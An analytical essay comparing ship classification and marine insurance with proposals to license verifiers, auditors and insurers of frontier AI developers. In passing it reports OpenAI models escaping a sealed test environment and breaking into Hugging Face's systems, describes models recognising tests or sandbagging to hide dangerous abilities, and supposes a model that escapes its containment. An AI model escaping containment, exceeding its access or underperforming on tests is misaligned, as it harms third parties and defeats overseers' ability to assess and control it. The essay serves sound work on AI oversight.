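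Licensing is therefore the more important safeguard. Weil doubts that it would work, because a government with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would hardly need them. That overstates the problem, since checking a sample of examinations takes fewer experts than doing them all. Hadfield adds that there would probably be fewer verifiers than AI companies for the government to watch. But this advantage is small at the frontier, where there are only a handful of developers and Connecticut alone could license five verifiers.

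*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to make audits harder to weaken. It recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation, as a similar body already does for the accountants of American public companies. Ball and Weil both co-authored the paper, which suggests that people who disagree about liability can still agree on much of this.

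The proposal also defines four levels of audit, ranked by how much each can prove. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, so a pass depends partly on the company's honesty. At the second level, the auditor sees more confidential information and covers the company more broadly. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

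An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues propose listing the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers. The government would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, set the minimum amount and check that the insurers could pay claims. Insurers would examine the developers themselves or hire experts to do it. A large training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), would trigger a new assessment. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but the insurer would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

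Weil thinks customers cannot provide this discipline because much of the harm from frontier AI falls on outsiders. During a hacking test in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time, so it could not have bargained for better safeguards.

Weil acknowledges that the argument is weaker for the worst disasters. An insurer that would go bankrupt before losses reached trillions of dollars has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about losses that large. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. Frontier developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as American nuclear operators do. Weil expects precautions such as better containment,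 taken against ordinary losses, to reduce the extreme risks too.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose society would want a developer to spend $100 million a year on safety, but competition leads it to spend only $60 million. Insurance makes it more relaxed, and spending falls to $45 million. If the insurer's conditions then add $30 million, spending rises to $75 million and insurance has helped. If they add only $10 million, the total is $55 million and insurance has made matters worse. (The figures are invented.)

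Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential where companies would otherwise take far too little care. Frontier developers fit this description because they are racing for market share and could not pay for a large enough disaster. Research that makes AI safer also helps their rivals, so each has a reason to spend too little on it. But Trout does not expect the benefit to come about by itself, and favours a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual insurer owned by the developers. Under this proposal, a developer could not meet the requirement through a captive (a subsidiary that insures only its parent), because it would not be independent enough to restrain the parent.

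The mutual would resemble a shipowners' club, but Trout's model is nuclear power. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) argues that insurers can price rare disasters. Its main evidence is that in the 1970s insurers expected a serious reactor incident about once in 400 years of operation, which was roughly right, while a government report had put it at once in 20,000. The estimate is impressive, but reactors change far less from year to year than frontier models do. Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but did the research before joining it.

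### What cyber insurance suggests

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff are the main sceptics. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they examine cyber insurance, which many insurers treat as the model for insuring AI. According to CSIS's summary, they found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped to finance the criminals.

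This is a serious problem for Weil's argument, because cyber insurers also had their own money at stake. An insurer can profit by charging its customers enough overall, without making any of them safer. It can also reduce its losses by avoiding blame instead of preventing harm. Trout concedes that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers sometimes kept investigators from telling a company what had gone wrong, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

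Trout answers that cyber insurers have recently improved. They scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on requiring certain controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. Even a crude premium can discourage risky activity if it rises with a developer's size. But such a premium gives a developer little reason to be more careful than a rival of the same size.

The two sides reach different conclusions but agree on some points. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to make companies report AI incidents in a standard form, and Trout also wants insurers to have shared incident data. Neither side expects the market to produce good safety rules without government help.

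### Cover that is available and cover that insurers exclude

The closest existing equivalent to requiring class is AIUC-1, a safety and reliability standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. AIUC insures only companies certified under this standard, and outside evaluators check them every quarter. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, and its policyholders include the voice-AI company ElevenLabs.

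Other specialist insurers offer narrower or smaller policies. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and Armilla covers up to $25 million in losses from errors and poor performance. These policies suit companies that sell or use AI products, but they are far too small for a frontier developer's largest risks.

Ordinary business policies may soon cover fewer losses involving AI. Standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability insurance became available in January 2026, and more than 60 American insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions. State regulators have approved over 80 per cent of the requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could let it reject a claim merely because the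 lawsuit mentions AI.

Approved exclusions are not necessarily in use, and the insurer AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, partly because insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies. They may be right about everyday business losses, but the fears are harder to dismiss for frontier developers, since one faulty model could harm thousands of insured companies at once.

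### What frontier developers hold

Little public information exists about developers' own insurance. The best figure is for OpenAI, which had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to people familiar with the policy cited by the Financial Times in October 2025. That figure is now more than a year old. CSIS gives no figure for Anthropic and does not mention a safety certificate as a condition of OpenAI's cover.

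Even if all $300 million were available for one accident, it would cover less than a third of the smallest property loss that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. Anthropic agreed to pay five times as much, $1.5 billion, to settle a copyright case, and CSIS says the money came from the company's own funds. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers.

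Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives. A captive can help a company put money aside, but unless it buys substantial reinsurance, it gives no outsider a reason to demand safer behaviour. Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, though it separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. These terms do not bind an injured third party, who could still sue the developer.

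A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere outlines a larger scheme. As CSIS describes it, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million of a loss, and an industry-funded pool would add tens of billions. CSIS proposes that the federal government back both. The layers closely resemble the International Group's, but CSIS takes the design from American nuclear insurance.

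### Who compares AI with shipping

Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and Ray Eitel-Porter of the University of Cambridge make the most direct comparison, in an article for Tech Monitor. They argue that the ship register of 1764 gave merchants and insurers confidence in a vessel and became essential to maritime trade. In their view, AI needs similar assurance. They welcome a British government plan to develop the AI assurance profession, but regret that it does not lead towards a single benchmark like Lloyd's.

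Their comparison is with the early register, which the underwriters paid for, not with today's classification societies. That register was also a less settled benchmark than they imply, because it favoured London-built ships and had a rival in the Red Book.

CSIS uses marine insurance as a comparison for AI, but not ship classification. It says that in 2012 the United States and its allies cut Iran's oil exports by denying tankers insurance from the mutual clubs, and concludes that a tanker without insurance cannot dock. Some ports have since accepted uninsured tankers from the shadow fleet. CSIS's examples of verification are fire codes, car crash tests and Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation.

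## Applying the shipping model to AI developers

Six parts of the shipping system could carry over to AI developers: the certificate, the insurance condition, the transfer rule, outside inspection, the certifier's liability, and a gate, such as a port that can turn away ships without the right papers. Most have at least a partial counterpart in AI.

| Part | In shipping | Closest counterpart in AI |
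|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Class | A pass from a verifier |
| Insurance condition | Clubs and hull insurers require approved class | AIUC insures only companies certified under its standard |
| Transfer rule | PR1A, the IACS procedure | None for verifiers; American rules on changing financial auditors come close |
| Outside inspection | Port state control | Government testing institutes |
| Certifier's liability | RINA's payment after the *Erika*; little elsewhere | The FRONTIER Act bill would make verifiers almost immune |
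| Gate | Ports, charterers and cargo buyers | None that covers every developer |

### A certificate for a model that keeps changing

A class certificate rests partly on steel measurements, which a second technician can repeat and compare with fixed limits. Safety evaluations of AI models are much less settled. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators define dangerous capabilities differently and often don't state their criteria for passing, and small differences in method can change the result. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but if it finds nothing, the model may be safe or the tester may not have tried hard enough.

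Unlike the steel that a ship surveyor measures, an AI model can also change how it behaves during a test. It may recognise the test and behave better than usual, or it may perform badly on purpose so that the test misses a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer can also spoil a test by accident if the questions end up in the model's training data.

Some of a verifier's work is closer to a ship surveyor's measurements of steel. A verifier can check whether customers are using the same model that it tested, whether the developer followed its own release procedure, and who can copy the model's weights. Brundage and colleagues also suggest adding marked items to a test set, which can later reveal whether a developer has trained a model on it. However, even steel measurements are less conclusive than they seem, as the 7,000 readings taken on the *Erika* showed.

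A verifier needs good access as well as good tests. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues reported that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, saw a model's training data or internal workings, and seldom had more than a few weeks, sometimes only days, for their work. The paper roughly estimates that an audit at its lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that continuous work at the highest levels would cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer could easily pay that. Audits are limited more by developers' willingness to open their records and by the supply of specialists, since probably only a few hundred people work full time on such evaluations.

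A five-year survey cycle would be too long for AI developers because they change their models so often. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a verifier to report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of a bill for the state's pilot describes a similar duty to reassess a model after a material change in its training data, deployment or intended use.

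These rules make the short life of a certificate manageable, provided the verifier learns of changes to the model. A classification society depends on the owner to report damage between surveys, and a verifier without automatic monitoring would depend on the developer in the same way. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new examination. The threshold needs to be high enough that verifiers can keep up with the examinations, but low enough that the certificate still describes the model in use.

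### Insurance for a handful of developers

An AI insurance condition would need insurers willing to offer enough cover, a list of verifiers they accept, and developers who cannot do without the insurance. Shipping clubs can offer high limits because they spread losses over thousands of ships. Frontier developers are few. In this invented comparison, both groups have the same expected losses:

| Invented figures | 5,000 ships | 5 AI developers |
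|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large loss, per member per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Size of a large loss | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Expected losses per year | $500 million | $500 million |
| Chance of a year with no large loss | 0.7% | 95% |
| Years of premiums needed to pay for one large loss | 0.2 | 20 |

If premiums just cover expected losses, the shipowners' mutual has some claims nearly every year and can adjust what it charges members, while the developers' mutual would probably go years without a claim and then need twenty years' worth of premiums at once.

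The table assumes that one member's loss doesn't make another's more likely. That is doubtful for AI, because developers may rely on the same open-source code or on safety techniques with the same unknown weakness. If all five members had a loss in the same year, the total would be $50 billion, equal to 100 years of premiums. Trout estimates that the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a single faulty software update, cost tens of billions of dollars worldwide.

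Trout concedes that pooling does little for rare, very large risks. The case for insuring them is that an insurer with enough money at stake has a strong reason to study the risk, monitor the policyholder and demand safeguards. American nuclear power also has few operators, and it relies on both a mutual and a jointly owned insurer. Governments can also take on the largest losses. The American terrorism insurance programme, which Weil cites as a model, caps total payouts at $100 billion a year.

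A government would probably have to make that promise before the first disaster. After the attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they quickly restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover. If AI developers needed insurance to operate, a similar withdrawal could shut down careful developers along with careless ones.

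The largest developers might not need an outside insurer. The International Group's reinsurance reaches about $3.35 billion, including its overspill cover, while the developers that the FRONTIER Act bill classes as very large have each spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. Unlike a shipowner with one old tanker, companies of that size can use a captive, an insurer they own, as Google and Microsoft already do. A developer that insures itself this way can ignore an outside insurer's demand for a certificate.

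Trout's proposed insurance mandate would close this route because it would not count captives. If the developers did not then form a mutual, the government could make insurers set up a joint company to cover them. But a mutual with five members would have trouble disciplining any of them. American antitrust law exempts much of the insurance business but not boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival. It would need published, objective conditions for membership, much like those IACS adopted after its competition case. Expelling a member would also cost the mutual roughly a fifth of its premium income, whereas a shipping club loses very little when it expels one tanker.

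### A developer changes verifiers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can work for days on customers' computers. Verifier A finds that the model sometimes escapes from its restricted test environment, and makes the certificate conditional on stronger containment by 1 June. The work and the delayed release would cost $200 million. On 10 May the developer applies to verifier B instead.

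If there is no transfer rule, B starts afresh. It has three weeks and the same access as an ordinary customer, and it never sees the escape. It asks for $50 million of improvements, all of which A had also wanted. Changing verifiers costs the developer $20 million in fees, staff time and lost goodwill, so it saves $130 million overall. This can happen even if B is honest, because the developer can approach several verifiers and only has to find one whose tests miss the problem.

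Suppose that open findings and test records follow the developer, as they follow a ship under PR1A. The developer's application to B authorises A to release A's findings. B receives a list of A's conditions and their deadlines within days, and the test records within a month. B must require the developer to complete the containment work by 1 June. But if the rule copies PR1A exactly, B also decides whether the work is good enough, because the condition was not yet overdue when the developer applied. If B accepts only half of the remaining $150 million of work as sufficient, the developer still gains by leaving A, unless A has to approve the work.

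| Invented figures, $ million | No transfer rule | Findings follow, B approves the work | Findings follow, A approves the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of staying with A | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Cost of the work after switching | 50 | 125 | 200 |
| Cost of switching | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Gain or loss from switching** | **+130** | **+55** | **−20** |

The rule in the last column is close to Liberia's rule for ships. It removes the profit from switching, but it gives A power over a developer that wants to leave. The developer would therefore need somewhere to appeal, also because A's finding could be wrong, which is more likely with a contested safety test than with a measurement of steel.

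The developer can also avoid A's finding by dropping the model, releasing a successor a few weeks later, and arguing that the finding concerned a different product. A shipowner can't do this by renaming a tanker, because the hull is still the same. A transfer rule for AI would therefore have to attach findings to the developer and presume that a successor has the same flaw until tests show otherwise.

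The developer might also leave before A has finished testing. IACS's PR1A partly deals with this for ships by requiring the losing society to warn the gaining society if a recent survey whose report has not yet arrived might lead to further conditions. A verifier could have the same duty to pass on worrying results from unfinished tests.

Test records need more protection than a table of steel thicknesses, because a developer that obtained verifier A's questions could train its next model on them, and some records might help an attacker. The records should therefore go directly from one verifier to the other, without PR1A's fallback of relying on the owner's own copy.

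The FRONTIER Act bill's section on verifiers has no rule about changing them. But verifiers would have to send each report to the government at the same time as to the developer, and both would have to keep the full report and its supporting material for at least five years. When a developer changed verifiers, the government would therefore already have the old verifier's findings, and the bill's general rulemaking power is probably broad enough for regulators to require the new verifier to read them.

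Financial auditing has a rule that relies more on public disclosure. When an auditor leaves an American listed company, the company must announce it within four business days and disclose certain disagreements, as Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) explains. The company must also ask the old auditor for a letter saying whether it agrees with these disclosures, and publish the letter. If the new auditor accepts an accounting method that the old one rejected, the company may have to show what its accounts would have looked like under the old auditor's view. Similarly, B's certificate could state what A would have required, so that insurers and customers could judge the difference for themselves.

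A good transfer rule would still let developers change verifiers. According to the Center for Audit Quality (2025), just under 30 per cent of serious corrections to American companies' accounts between 2005 and 2024 followed a change of auditor in the previous year. Some new auditors may have found errors that their predecessors had missed. Troubled companies may also change auditors more often, so the figure does not show how much a fresh examination helps. It is still a reason not to tie developers to their first verifier.

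### Inspectors the developer did not choose

Government institutes could do for AI what port state control does for ships. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, while its American counterpart has far fewer resources. But developers have mostly given outside evaluators access voluntarily, and an evaluator who depends on an invitation may hesitate to publish a damaging result.

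The FRONTIER Act would let the government order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an earlier finding. But a licensed verifier could do the assessment, and the bill does not require that it be a different verifier from the one whose finding is in doubt. To match port state control, the government would need its own inspectors, or at least the right to choose the second verifier.

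It would also have to let inspectors examine more than the model's answers, because an inspector who can only send questions to the finished model is in much the same position as the port inspectors who never entered the *Erika*'s tanks.

The Paris MoU's method of rating societies would not transfer to AI because it requires at least 60 inspections of a society's ships over three years. If five developers each received two reports a year, even a single verifier writing all of them would produce only 30 in three years. An overseer could instead build a model with a known hidden flaw, give every verifier a copy, and see which of them found it. Doing the same with a tanker would be expensive.

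### What a verifier would owe for a wrong pass

The proposed FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers more than most courts have protected classification societies. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. They could not sue for property damage, so under a similar rule RINA would have owed nothing for the oil on Brittany's beaches.

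One argument for this immunity is that a verifier that charges $1 million for an audit could not pay for a $1 billion accident, and few firms would enter a new profession on those terms. But a cap on liability would address that problem without total immunity. If a verifier earned $3 million a year from a developer, a cap of ten times the annual fee would put $30 million at risk, somewhat less than RINA paid. That could be enough to make a verifier read its own test results before issuing a certificate. A verifier would still find the loss harder to bear than RINA did, because RINA could spread the cost over a large fleet.

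The bill relies on the threat of losing the licence instead. Connecticut could likewise withdraw a verifier's approval if harm caused by a model it had passed exposed a serious deficiency in the verifier's methods. The threat is strong if developers can easily move to another verifier. If there were only two or three verifiers, the government might hesitate to close one, much as the European Commission would find it hard to stop recognising a society that certifies thousands of ships.

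### Who should pay the verifier

Weil's historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted to know which electrical products were dangerous. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. The people frontier AI could hurt are often not its buyers, so for AI Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. American car insurers fund the institute, which rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians.

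| Arrangement | Reason to be strict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays a verifier | The verifier's reputation and licence | A strict verifier may lose the client |
| The insurer pays a verifier | The insurer wants to know what it is covering | The insurer may want a cheap test, or one limited to losses it would pay for |
| The insurer does the verifying | The insurer pays if it is wrong | A strict insurer may lose the client, and its liability stops at the policy limit |

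Having the insurer pay the verifier removes the most obvious conflict of interest, because the customer then wants an accurate report even if it is unfavorable. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They also mention a levy on the whole industry, under which the verifier's income would not depend on any one developer or insurer.

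Shipping has long combined certificates that owners pay for with insurers who bear losses. The *Erika*'s club had its own money at stake, but the ship still sailed. One possible explanation is that the club's stake was too small, since it paid only €12.8 million of roughly €500 million of damage. Suppose an extra survey of the tanks had cost €100,000 and reduced the chance of such a spill by half a percentage point. The survey would have reduced expected damage by €2.5 million but the club's expected payout by only €64,000, so a club that cared only about its own money would not have ordered it.

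The certificate gave the insurers another reason not to look, since each could reasonably hope that RINA had already inspected the tanks properly.

An AI insurer could easily end up in the same position. Trout puts the worldwide cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion. If an AI system caused a loss of that size, OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay 3 per cent of it, close to the share the *Erika*'s club paid. Weil accepts that putting an insurer's money at risk isn't sufficient by itself, and wants high mandatory limits with enough capital behind them. The *Erika* case suggests that insurers should also see the verifier's test records before a loss and repeat some of the tests themselves, instead of only asking whether the developer has passed.

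### What could act as the port

A tanker has to enter a port to earn money, and the shadow fleet grew because some ports and buyers accepted papers from other classifiers and insurers. AI has no single equivalent of a port, but several kinds of organisation could refuse to deal with an uncertified developer.

Cloud providers control much of the computing power that developers need. The FRONTIER Act bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), and only a large data centre can train such a model in a reasonable time. Cloud providers also see much of what their customers do, and cyber insurers already use them as a source of information. But a cloud provider earns money from the developer, as a classification society does from the shipowner, so it would need a legal duty to refuse service. Some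 developers also own their data centres, and Google both builds frontier models and sells cloud computing, so it would be checking itself and its competitors.

**Large customers** can ask AI developers for a certificate without waiting for a law, much as charterers ask for a ship to be classed. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes a chain in which sellers of AI need insurance to win business contracts and need safeguards to get the insurance. This probably works best for risks that worry the customer, such as leaked data or costly errors. A bank has much less reason to pay for protection against an attack on somebody else. A developer that earns most of its income from ordinary consumers could also ignore the banks' demands.

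**Governments** are large customers too, and public procurement is probably the quickest way to make certification a condition of doing business. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require the frontier companies they buy from to have audits and insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The FRONTIER Act bill would not affect states' purchasing rules, so a state could still demand a certificate as a buyer. But a government may want the best model badly enough to waive the condition, as the United States waived some of its sanctions on Russian oil when supplies ran short. A developer that doesn't need public contracts can also avoid the condition altogether.

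The strongest gate would be market access, meaning a law that forbids developers to operate in a country without a certificate. None of the current American proposals quite does this. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that refused to hire a verifier would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That is about a fifth of annual revenue for a company just above the bill's threshold, but under 1 per cent for one earning $50 billion a year. The government could also seek a court order, but a bad report would not automatically stop the developer from operating.

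The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a power similar to a port's power to detain ships. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could suspend or restrict it for 45 days based on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable period of 90 days based on a full finding. Violating such an order could bring a penalty of up to $10 million a day. This power is limited to emergencies, whereas a port can also turn away a ship merely because its papers are missing.

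The European Union comes somewhat closer to using market access. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must let qualified independent evaluators examine their models, if they can find any. In return, the EU presumes that they comply with its AI Act. Brundage and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed.

Even a strict national certification requirement would miss some models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can run it, including in countries that don't require a certificate. A tanker can be checked when it returns to port, but a downloaded model never has to return, so the check would have to happen before publication.

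For some dangers, a certificate requested by a customer or government buyer still comes too late. OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test, when no buyer was in a position to ask for one. The FRONTIER Act bill would require verifiers to assess a developer's internal use of its models as well. But blocking uncertified internal use would require control over the computing power, and developers that own their data centres would not need anyone else's permission to use it.
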